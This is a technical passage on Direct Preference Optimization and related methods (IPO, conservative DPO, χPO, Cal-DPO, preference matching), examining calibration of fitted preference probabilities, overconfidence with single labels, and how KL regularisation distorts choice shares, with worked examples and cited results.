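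Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by β times (1 − the fitted probability of the label), so pairs whose labels the model already predicts confidently have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) also describes the reference's contribution as a constant offset for each example, and adds that a reference which ranks a pair wrongly pushes σ towards its flat region, where gradients are small. This cannot be true at the start of training, because the policy's own log-odds then cancel the offset and every pair has the same weight. The problem appears later in training. By the time the policy gives the two responses equal probability, it has moved far from the reference and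 the weight on the pair has shrunk.

### Why β and the reference drop out of the fitted probability

Suppose a share q of people prefer y1 to y2, and the model's fitted probability is p. With many labels, the average loss on this pair is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

DPO's expected loss is the expected logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so its minimum is at p = q, where p is the model's probability that A is preferred and q is the share of labels favouring A. The gradient gives the same result. If 70% of labels favour A, they raise A's log-odds with a total weight of 0.7(1 − p), while the other labels lower them with a weight of 0.3p. These weights are equal at p = 0.7. The factor β multiplies both, so it doesn't change where they are equal, and the reference model affects them only through p.

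Getting one pair right is easy. For p to equal q on every pair at once, several premises have to hold.

DPO can fit people's preferences exactly only if they follow the Bradley-Terry model. Every fitted log-odds is a difference between two implicit rewards, so the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the fitted log-odds of A over C are 0.847 + 0.847, a preference of 84.5%. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences have the Bradley-Terry form if and only if, for every three responses, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. When they don't, a larger network cannot remove the error.

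The policy must be flexible enough to reproduce the human preference shares. Let r be a reward that reproduces them. The policy π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z has an implicit reward equal to r minus a constant, so it fits every pair perfectly. This policy exists for any β above zero and any reference that gives every response a positive probability. At β = 0, the fitted probability would be 0.5 for every policy. A real network may not be able to represent the policy that fits perfectly, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a three-response example in which a policy with a single parameter reverses people's preferences.

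The data must include enough labels for its frequencies to equal the true shares, since a pair with a single label has a frequency of 0 or 1. The comparisons must also cover all the responses, because the loss constrains only the ratios between responses that labellers compared. The loss can therefore fall while the policy shifts probability to a worse response that nobody labelled, as a counterexample in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows.

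Under these premises p = q on every pair, and solving for the policy gives

log(π(y1)/π(y2)) = log(π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2)) + (1/β) · log(q/(1 − q))

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) proves that, at DPO's optimum, the policy's log-odds between two responses equal the reference model's log-odds plus 1/β times the log-odds that people prefer the first response to the second. It also shows that RLHF with a perfect reward model has the same optimum. Changing the reference therefore shifts the policy's log-odds by the same amount as the reference's, and changing β scales the difference between them. DPO computes its fitted preference probability from β times that difference, so the reference and β cancel out and the probability depends only on what people prefer.

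Real training never reaches the minimum loss exactly, but if it gets close, the error in the fitted preferences is limited. The amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum is the average KL divergence of the fitted preferences from the human ones. If this excess is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that the root-mean-square gap between p and q is at most 10 percentage points. Wills and colleagues give a related bound on the share of labels that the implicit reward predicts correctly. At the same excess loss, that share is at most 20 percentage points below the best achievable. They call this a calibration inequality, using "calibration" in the learning-theory sense of a guarantee that lowering one loss also lowers another, not in the sense of comparing probabilities with frequencies.

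### The two-answer example under DPO

For the prompt on which 70% of people prefer A, log(q/(1 − q)) is 0.847. DPO therefore raises A's log-odds by 0.847/β above their value under the reference model, which gives the same choice shares as RLHF.

| β | A's share under the reference | Rise in A's log-odds | A's choice share after DPO | Fitted preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 8.47 | 99.98% | 70% |
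| 0.1 | 10% | 8.47 | 99.8% | 70% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.847 | 20.6% | 70% |

All three policies would score perfectly if the calibration of their implicit rewards were tested on new labels, although none of their choice shares is close to 70%.

The fitted probability is correct only when computed with the β and reference used in training. For the policy in the middle row, using the even reference instead of the 10% one gives 65%. For the policy in the top row, using β = 1 instead of 0.1 gives 99.98%, which is just the policy's choice share. A different β or reference leaves the fitted probability unchanged only if the policy is retrained with it.

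### When the better response stays less likely

In the bottom row, the implicit reward is correct and ranks A above B, but the policy still generates B far more often. DPO has raised A's share from 10% to 20.6%, where the loss is at its minimum.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the preferred response fails to become the more likely one exactly when the reference model's odds against it are at least (q/(1 − q))^(1/β). For a 70% preference (q = 0.7), the threshold is 2.3 to 1 at β = 1 and about 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1. Odds of 4,800 to 1 are common between longer texts, though they would be extreme between "coffee" and "tea". If the average token has a probability of 0.7, 24 extra tokens make a response about 5,000 times less probable.

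Chen and colleagues express the same obstacle in terms of the loss. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on the pair falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the reference's log-odds against the preferred response, so the fitted probability must reach σ(βc). With the 10% reference and β = 1, that threshold is 90%. Since only 70% of people prefer A, a policy that generated A more often than B would have to overstate their preference by at least 20 points. At β = 0.1 the threshold is 55.5%, which a calibrated fit of 70% exceeds.

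Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that DPO and RLHF optimise fundamentally different objectives whenever the condition for a correct ranking fails. The theorem in Chen and colleagues, which has no such condition, contradicts this, and the 20.6% in the table is the optimum of both objectives. The derivation of DPO needs only the formula for π*, which can be inverted regardless of which response π* makes likelier. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can also produce a policy that ranks the worse response higher, and they consider this a proper trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference. Their analysis does show that neither method guarantees that the better response will be the likelier one.

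DPO and PPO can produce different models even though they share an optimum. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared methods across 22 runs. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. At least one method must therefore have stopped short of the shared optimum.

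### How trained models rank responses

Chen and colleagues also measured how often real models rank responses correctly. They define ranking accuracy as the share of labelled pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. The accuracy of the implicit reward is instead the share of pairs in which training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the other, relative to the reference model.

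They evaluated more than a dozen open models on samples of 1,000 pairs from common preference datasets. For four preference-tuned models, they also computed the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce. This requires the share of people who prefer each response, which most datasets do not report, so they used the AlpacaFarm validation set, where four people had judged each pair. They repeated the calculation for five values of β between 0.01 and 10.

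| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal, median over β | Ranking accuracy per token | Ideal per token, median over β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The per-token columns use length normalisation, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. Without it, the models score below chance, probably because people tend to prefer the longer response and length lowers a response's probability. Normalisation removes most of this length effect, but models do not generate text from normalised probabilities, so it is unclear what the normalised figures imply for behaviour.

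The ideal figures are probably too high. When all four people agreed, Chen and colleagues treated the preference as odds of about 1,000 to 1. At β = 0.1, this lets a perfectly trained policy overcome reference odds of up to e^69 against the preferred response. If the true share of people who prefer that response were 85%, the limit would be e^17. The ideal figures also assume perfect training on these pairs, which some of the models may never have seen.

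A training experiment avoids both problems. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, three times each, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run, which they describe most fully, the loss kept falling and the gap in implicit reward kept widening. But when the validation loss reached its lowest point, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting began. The pairs with the largest reference errors had much longer responses than the easy pairs. For a pair with c = 50 and β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall from 0.693 to 0.007 before the ranking changed.

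These results come from one training dataset. They concern the policy's odds between exact strings and are not evidence that the fitted preference probabilities are wrong. An implicit reward can be perfectly calibrated even when ranking accuracy is low, as the bottom row of the two-answer table shows on a small scale.

Higher ranking accuracy is probably not worth pursuing for its own sake, either. Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality. They compared it with win rate, the share of prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's response to a baseline. The two rose together early in DPO training, but once the policy had moved far enough from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Chen and colleagues then trained more Pythia models with the reference's log-odds multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2. The two measures moved together when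 the factor was 1.25 or more, which strengthened the reference's influence on the policy. They suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

Later work has tried to correct the rankings without giving up the reference. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined UltraFeedback, a large dataset of preferences labelled by GPT-4. A stronger reference ranked fewer pairs wrongly, but even one that had already been through preference training gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. They argue that DPO stops correcting the policy too early on such pairs. With β = 1, suppose the reference's log-odds for the preferred response are −3 and the policy has raised them to −1. The policy still favours the rejected response by 2.7 to 1,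 but the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

Whether this is too early depends on the purpose. A weight of 0.12 means that the fitted probability is already 88%. If 70% of people prefer the response, 88% is too high, and raising the probability further would make it less accurate. If almost everyone prefers the response, 88% is too low, and the small weight only slows the probability's rise.

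Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, sets the reference's log-odds to zero on any pair where the reference favours the rejected response, and leaves the other pairs as in DPO. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks. The change worsens calibration when labellers disagree, because the same two responses then enter the loss in both orders, and HyPO drops the reference in only one of them. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, the reference gives A a choice share of 10%, and β = 1. HyPO then drops the reference for labels that favour A and keeps it for labels that favour B. Its loss is lowest when A's choice share is 60%, against 20.6% under DPO. At HyPO's minimum, the formula for A's labels implies that 60% of people prefer A, and the formula for B's labels implies 93%.

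## Why fitted preference probabilities become overconfident on real data

DPO's fitted preference probabilities match people's preferences for any reference model and β, but only under assumptions that real data rarely meet. Most obviously, there are too few labels, because datasets often record a single judgement per pair.

### One label per pair

If 70% of people prefer A to B but a dataset has only one label for the pair, the observed preference rate for A is either 100% or 0%. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analyse how DPO fits such a label in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The loss on the pair is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ, the log-ratio gap, is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference. The loss keeps falling towards zero as Δ grows, so the best fit is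 an infinite gap, at which the policy never produces the rejected response.

No choice of β prevents this overconfidence when the labels are unanimous. A fitted probability of 99% requires a gap of 46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1, but in both cases a larger gap lowers the loss further. β limits how far the policy moves when 70% of labels favour A, because the optimal gap is then 0.847/β, but with unanimous labels the optimal gap is infinite for every β. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL term restrains the policy less and less as the recorded preferences approach certainty.

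Collecting a few more labels per pair doesn't eliminate overconfidence, because the labels can all agree even when people don't. If 80% of people prefer A, all three labels will be for A 51% of the time, and all ten will be for A 11% of the time.

Memorising labels can greatly worsen calibration. Suppose people split 70:30 on each of many pairs, and a network memorises one label per pair with 99% confidence. A new annotator agrees with the recorded label with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, so the model's ECE on new labels for the same pairs is 0.41.

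A network that cannot memorise every pair is less prone to overconfidence, because labels on similar pairs then act like repeated labels on one pair, and the fitted probability can settle near their average. The premises about flexibility and data therefore conflict, since a policy flexible enough to reproduce every true share can also reproduce every accidental label. Stopping training early helps, but the fitted probability then depends on β. If training stops when the gap reaches 10, the fitted probability is 73% at β = 0.1 and 99.3% at β = 0.5.

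A separate reward model has the same loss and infinite optimum, but Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its reward differences stay finite, so the KL term in policy training still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how developers usually train reward models, and a reward model trained for many passes over the same labels would lose the advantage.

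### IPO's squared loss

Azar and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the log-odds. They consider maximising the average of Ψ(q) minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference. The variable q is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the policy that generated the data, Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ plays the role of β. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The log-odds grow without limit as q approaches 1, so raising q from 99% to 99.33% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

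Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead. The reward is now a win rate between 0 and 1, and the optimal log-ratio gap between two responses is the difference in their win rates divided by τ. The gap can never exceed 1/τ. The loss for a labelled pair is

(Δ − 1/(2τ))²

so each label pulls the gap towards a finite target. Let h be the gap in favour of A, and suppose a share p of labels favour A. The expected loss is

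p(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))²

which is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ). Solving for p gives p = ½ + τh, so the label frequency is a linear function of the gap. With p = 0.7 and τ = 0.1, the optimal gap is 2, and ½ + 0.1 × 2 returns 0.7.

| Labels favouring A | DPO's gap, β = 0.1 | IPO's gap, τ = 0.1 | A's choice share after IPO, reference at 50% | A's choice share after IPO, reference at 10% |
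|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4 | 98.2% | 85.8% |
| 100% | infinite | 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% |

IPO's loss is a rescaled Brier score. If the forecast is ½ + τh, the squared distance between the forecast and a label for A is (τh − ½)², which is IPO's loss multiplied by τ². Moving from DPO to IPO replaces the logarithmic score with the Brier score and the logistic curve with a straight line. Both scores are strictly proper, so both methods recover the true share of people who prefer A if there are enough labels per pair. With only one label per pair, both put the probability of the labelled preference at 100%. IPO limits how far that label can move the policy, as Azar and colleagues intended, but its estimate of people's preferences is just as overconfident as DPO's.

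Tests of IPO's calibration have to use the linear formula, because DPO's formula would make a perfectly fitted policy look underconfident. For the gap of 2, DPO's formula gives σ(0.2), or 55%.

IPO's objective also makes sense for preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But reading a pair's share from its gap assumes that margins above 50% add up, so that A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. Suppose three responses are equally common in the data, and 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 84.5% prefer A to C, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. IPO's optimum then implies 68.2% for A over B and 86.3% for A over C. These errors are small, but more data would not remove them. Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on small problems with a handful of fixed options. Their comparisons illustrate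 the argument about deterministic labels but give little idea of how much it matters for a language model.

### Smoothing and weighting the labels

Label smoothing keeps DPO's logarithm and changes the labels. It treats each one as if it had a probability ε of being wrong, so the loss becomes

(1 − ε) × (DPO loss for the recorded label) + ε × (DPO loss for the opposite label)

This version is called conservative DPO. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, prove that with a loss of the same form, the reward difference settles at log((1 − ε)/ε), which is finite for any ε above zero. At ε = 0.1, the fitted probability of the recorded label is 90%. They trained conservative DPO with ε = 0.25 and β = 0.6, which puts the fitted probability at 75% and the log-ratio gap at 1.8.

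Smoothing removes the infinite gap but uses the same ε for every pair. With ε = 0.1 and one label per pair, a flexible policy assigns 90% to the labelled preference, whether 95% or 55% of people share it. A well-chosen ε can make the average confidence right, but both pairs still get the same confidence. When a pair has many labels, smoothing also adds error. If 70% of labels favour A, ε = 0.1 moves the fitted probability to 66%.

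Adjusting each pair by how much people disagree about it would be better. Some datasets record how strongly annotators prefer a response, but these ratings are a poor substitute for further labels when estimating disagreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested them on HelpSteer3, where several annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. It withheld one annotator's judgement at a time and checked whether strong ratings from the others predicted agreement with the withheld one. Among pairs on which the other annotators agreed, agreement with the withheld judgement was only 3.65 percentage points higher for strong ratings than for weak ones (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32).

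Another approach reduces the influence of unreliable pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) scales the training objective by a score that is 1 when reliable annotators agree and 0 when they disagree as much as possible. This slows the fitting of disputed pairs, which is useful when training is short. But multiplying the loss on a pair by a positive constant does not move its minimum, so a flexible policy trained for long enough reaches the same solution as it would without the scaling. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures agreement between the model and the annotator as 2p − 1, where p is the fitted probability of the recorded label. A value near −1 means that the model strongly favours the opposite label. This can flag a mistaken label only before the model memorises it, since a memorised mistake scores close to 1.

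### What the labelled pairs leave open

Incomplete coverage causes a separate problem, and extra labels on the same pairs don't help with it. Suppose labellers compared A with B and never saw C, and β = 1:

| | A | B | C | Fitted preference for A over B | Fitted preference for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Policy 1 | 63% | 27% | 10% | 70% | 58% |
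| Policy 2 | 7% | 3% | 90% | 70% | 1.7% |

Fitted probabilities can be exact on the labelled pairs and still be far too confident on a new one. Both trained policies have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the odds of A against B. But under Policy 2 the probabilities of A and B have both collapsed, and the model is almost certain that people prefer C to A, although it has no evidence about that comparison.

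The same drift occurs in real training. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and tracked the implicit rewards. The gap between preferred and rejected responses kept widening, but the implicit reward of the preferred responses fell below zero, so the policy gave them less probability than the reference did. The lost probability went to responses outside the data. *Cal-DPO* attributes poor results on reasoning and mathematics to this drop, since the preferred response in those tasks is often the correct one.

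Cal-DPO adds two squared terms to a version of the DPO loss. They pull log(π/π_ref) towards 1/(2β) for the preferred response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5, so the policy should make the preferred response about 148 times as likely as the reference model does. In the paper, calibration means agreement in scale between the implicit reward and the true reward, as distinct from a match between confidence and correctness, so Cal-DPO does not aim at calibrated probabilities. Without true rewards, it assigns +½ to every preferred response and −½ to every rejected one, so the targets are the same however strong the preference is.

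### Whether falling likelihoods do harm

Cal-DPO assumes that a preferred response should become more likely. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption and found that it holds only up to a point. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command R using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a set margin. They tried six settings of each method's main parameter. The training data were a version of UltraFeedback with 62,600 pairs and a private dataset of more than 100,000. They measured quality on 433 prompts as the probability, estimated by a separate reward model, that the trained model's answer beat one from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

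Quality rose and then fell as the preferred responses became more likely. A quadratic curve fitted the UltraFeedback results with 24.42% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 25.78% less for the larger one. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but an extra parameter alone would not normally reduce the error this much. The best models lay in the middle range, rather than combining the highest likelihood for preferred responses with the lowest for rejected ones. Under DPO and IPO, very large gaps between the two likelihoods accompanied declining quality after about 1,000 steps, so IPO's finite target does not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

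Response length does not seem to explain the pattern. The correlation between the likelihood of preferred responses and output length was −0.114 for the smaller model and 0.198 for the larger one, and neither was statistically significant. Shi and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower likelihood allows more varied answers, which helps on unfamiliar prompts. As evidence, they report that, within each method, models with lower likelihoods produced more distinct word sequences across prompts.

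Too much variety in a model's output is harmful, and two warning signs have been proposed. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens rose at first and later began to fall, often at about the point where quality peaked. One interpretation of the fall is that the model was shifting probability to tokens that do not appear in good responses. Under the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising while the total probability of the top ten tokens shrank, so the model increasingly picked unlikely tokens. Several large models' training recipes add a term that rewards the likelihood of preferred responses. Adding such a term made little difference to quality unless it changed that likelihood, and raising the likelihood too far also lowered quality.

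These findings conflict with the case for Cal-DPO less than they appear to, because Shi and colleagues judged open-ended answers, where many responses are good, while Cal-DPO's main gains were on reasoning benchmarks. However, Shi and colleagues estimated quality with a reward model, which could share the faults of the preference data. They also found that the gap on labelled pairs can keep growing after the policy has started to get worse. A larger gap means higher confidence in the fitted preferences, so confidence can rise late in training while quality falls.

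### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is inherently too weak for training on a fixed dataset. Errors in a reward estimate matter most for responses that the policy produces but the reference rarely does. They bound the average error under a new policy by a multiple of √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. This divergence is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference's responses. It grows far faster than KL when the policy favours responses that are rare under the reference, because it squares the ratio π/π_ref while KL takes its logarithm.

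With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to e^10, about 22,000. Adding a χ² term lowers this limit to about 11, up to a constant factor.

Their method, χPO, penalises both divergences and otherwise follows DPO's derivation. The implicit reward becomes

β · [ π(y)/π_ref(y) + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

A response that has become ten times as likely has a reward of 2.3β under DPO and 12.3β under χPO, so χPO can represent a large reward with a much smaller change in the policy. For a response that has become ten times less likely, the rewards are nearly equal, at −2.3β under DPO and −2.2β under χPO. χPO also caps the reward difference in the loss, so a preference label with no uncertainty can't push that difference to infinity.

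Huang and colleagues illustrate the argument with four responses, which show how a wrong guess about unlabelled text can ruin a policy. The reference produces a decent response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. With ten labelled pairs, it produces an excellent response (reward 1) and a worthless one (reward 0) 5% of the time each, and a second worthless one for the remaining 40%. The learner has to choose between two reward functions that differ only in which of the 5% responses is the excellent one. If neither appears in the data, it may choose wrongly. At β = 0.1, the formulas for the optimal policies then give these results:

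| | Decent response | Worthless response mistaken for excellent | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

In this example, DPO and χPO fit the same wrong reward function, so their fitted preference probabilities are identical and equally wrong. DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the preferred ones. χPO still improves on the reference policy because its χ² term protects the policy from the bad reward estimate, though it doesn't correct the estimate.

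Their main theorem bounds how far χPO's average reward can fall short of any other policy's. With n labelled pairs and β chosen well, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and C is the average of π/π_ref under the policy used for comparison. In the example, C is 2 for a policy that always gives the decent response and 20 for one that always gives the excellent response. χPO is therefore guaranteed to compete with any policy the data cover well. Earlier guarantees for DPO depended on the worst-covered policy in the whole class.

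The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimal policy, bounded implicit rewards, and response pairs drawn from the reference policy. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of true rewards, and the best β depends on C, which a developer does not know. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can offer such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences, so the theorem needs the Bradley-Terry assumption.

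The practical test used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained to write summaries. GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline, and the figures are win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
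| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO gets worse with repeated passes over the data, as one would expect if it is memorising labels. But comparing the methods at equal β favours χPO, because the same β keeps its policy much closer to the reference. The two methods do not differ significantly at the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, where DPO performs best. The experiment supports the narrower claim that χPO is less sensitive to poor settings.

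Even that experimental result needs independent confirmation, although the theorem does not depend on it. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) mention in passing in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that they could not reproduce the χ² results. They work with the same summarisation task and model family, so the remark carries some weight. But they also could not reproduce DPO's baselines on Anthropic's dialogue data using the official DPO code, which suggests that small implementation differences can decide such comparisons.

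### Measurements of calibration

The theory gives good reasons to expect DPO's preference probabilities to be overconfident on new pairs, but direct measurements are hard to find. A direct test would be to train a DPO model and a separate reward model on the same data, then compare the calibration of their probabilities on held-out pairs, ideally with several annotators per pair. No published study appears to have done this.

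*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) comes closest to comparing the calibration of DPO's implicit reward with that of a separate reward model. It plots how often the separate model agrees with human labels against the score difference between two summaries. It also trains DPO on the same preference data in the same order, but compares the two only on accuracy. DPO's implicit reward ended with lower validation accuracy across three model sizes and four random seeds. One suggested reason is that a reward made from differences in log-probability is harder to optimise. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also notes that the quality of DPO's reward depends on the language model's ability to generate text. Lower accuracy would mean greater overconfidence if DPO's probabilities were as extreme as the reward model's, but neither paper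 shows that they are.

Separate reward models are not a reliable standard either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used data with several annotators per pair and found that reward models predict similar reward differences for disputed pairs and for pairs on which annotators largely agree. This held even for models trained on every annotator's label, so the use of only one label per pair cannot be the whole explanation. The models may be unable to tell from the text which comparisons will divide people.

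Such a model could still pass a calibration test. Suppose 95% of people agree on half the pairs and 55% on the other half, and a model assigns 75% probability to the majority's choice on every pair. Its overall ECE is zero, although it is 20 points overconfident on the disputed pairs and 20 points underconfident on the rest. Its Brier score is 0.1875, against 0.1475 for a model that predicts the true shares. An evaluator can estimate ECE and the model's Brier score from many held-out pairs with one label each, but needs repeated labels to find out which pairs people dispute.

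## Splitting the KL term into entropy and closeness to the reference

A policy's choice shares can be far from human preferences even when its fitted preference probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The KL term distorts these shares because its entropy part is usually too weak to keep the policy giving minority answers, and its cross-entropy part pulls the policy towards answers that are likely under the reference. Several methods weight the two parts separately, some of them to bring choice shares closer to human preferences.

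### How the KL optimum distorts choice shares

The optimal policy under KL regularisation raises people's preference odds to the power 1/β. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of raters prefer one of two responses. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10, about a million to one, so the policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. At β = 0.01, the bottom of the usual range, the policy gives a response preferred by only 51% of raters 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for a policy that virtually ignores minority preferences.

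Tuning β cannot correct for an uneven reference. In the two-answer example with the 10% reference, β = 0.278 gives A a choice share of 70%, matching the share of people who prefer it. But if 80% of people preferred A, the same β would give A 94%, and if people were evenly divided, it would give A 10%.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself causes a loss of variety, even with a KL term, in two common situations. In the first, β is small, so modest differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. In the second, several responses have equal rewards, such as several correct proofs, and they keep their relative probabilities under the reference however small β is.

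### The regulariser that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues asked what a regulariser would have to look like for the policy's choice shares to equal those the reward model implies. For k possible responses with rewards r_i, they maximise

Σ π_i · (r_i + R(π_i))

where R is an unknown function of a response's probability. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total, so r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) must be the same for every response. Preference matching requires π_i to be proportional to e^(r_i), which means that r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives the condition

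R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C1 + C2/π

The two constants do not affect training. C1 adds the same amount for every policy, and the average of C2/π over the policy's responses is always kC2, because the probabilities cancel. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy. The only regulariser that guarantees matching is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. The proof assumes a fully flexible policy and perfect optimisation. It also relies on the exponential in the Bradley-Terry model, and Xiao and colleagues derive other regularisers for models that replace the exponential with a different increasing function.

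If R can depend on the response as well as on its probability, C2 may differ between responses, but C1 must still be the same for all of them. The KL term corresponds to R = −β log π + β log π_ref(y), which has the wrong weight on log π unless β = 1. When β = 1, log π_ref(y) takes the place of C1, but it varies between responses unless the reference is uniform, which no language model is. Training with the KL term therefore doesn't reproduce the human preference shares, even with a perfect reward model. Stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't change the training target.

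Xiao and colleagues also show that other common measures of distance from the reference, the f-divergences, have the same problem, because the reference's probabilities still multiply the result. However, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the right divergence is a powerful way to preserve diversity on checkable tasks, where training often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance of success over several.

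Both claims can be true, because a divergence can reduce collapse without producing a match. If the arguments of the KL divergence are swapped and β = 0.1, the probability of A on the two-answer prompt is 94% with the even reference and 90% with the reference that gives A 10%. These probabilities are less extreme than under the usual KL term but still far from 70%. The swapped divergence also keeps the reference's proportions among responses with equal rewards, and GX-Chen and colleagues warn that it may not cover all the good responses.

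### Why the entropy bonus alone produced gibberish

When Xiao and colleagues trained language models with the entropy bonus and no reference, the text became incoherent. They measured this with perplexity, the reciprocal of the typical token's probability. On 12,500 test samples, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,343.56, against about 7 after KL training. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, 7.15 against 5.48, but one of its sample texts consisted of the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times.

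They suspect that the number of possible responses is to blame. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. Matching gives each string a probability proportional to e^r, so meaningless strings can dominate simply because there are so many of them. If about ten tokens make sense at each position, meaningless strings outnumber sensible ones by a factor of about e^850. The reward model would have to score them some 850 points lower to keep them rare, and it was trained on little such text. In KL training, the reference keeps these strings rare by giving them very low probability.

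Conditional preference matching fixes this by bringing the reference back as a filter. Responses with a reference probability above a chosen cut-off receive the entropy bonus, while the rest receive the ordinary KL term. In theory, the policy then matches preferences among the responses above the cut-off, for any cut-off. The experiments used cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A whole 250-token response has a probability far below all of these, so the code presumably applies the cut-off to individual tokens, whereas the theorem is about whole responses.

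To test the method, Xiao and colleagues trained both models with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's choice shares and the reward model's probabilities. They called the average over prompts the preference matching divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly.

| Model | β | KL training | Best conditional version | Reduction |
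|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
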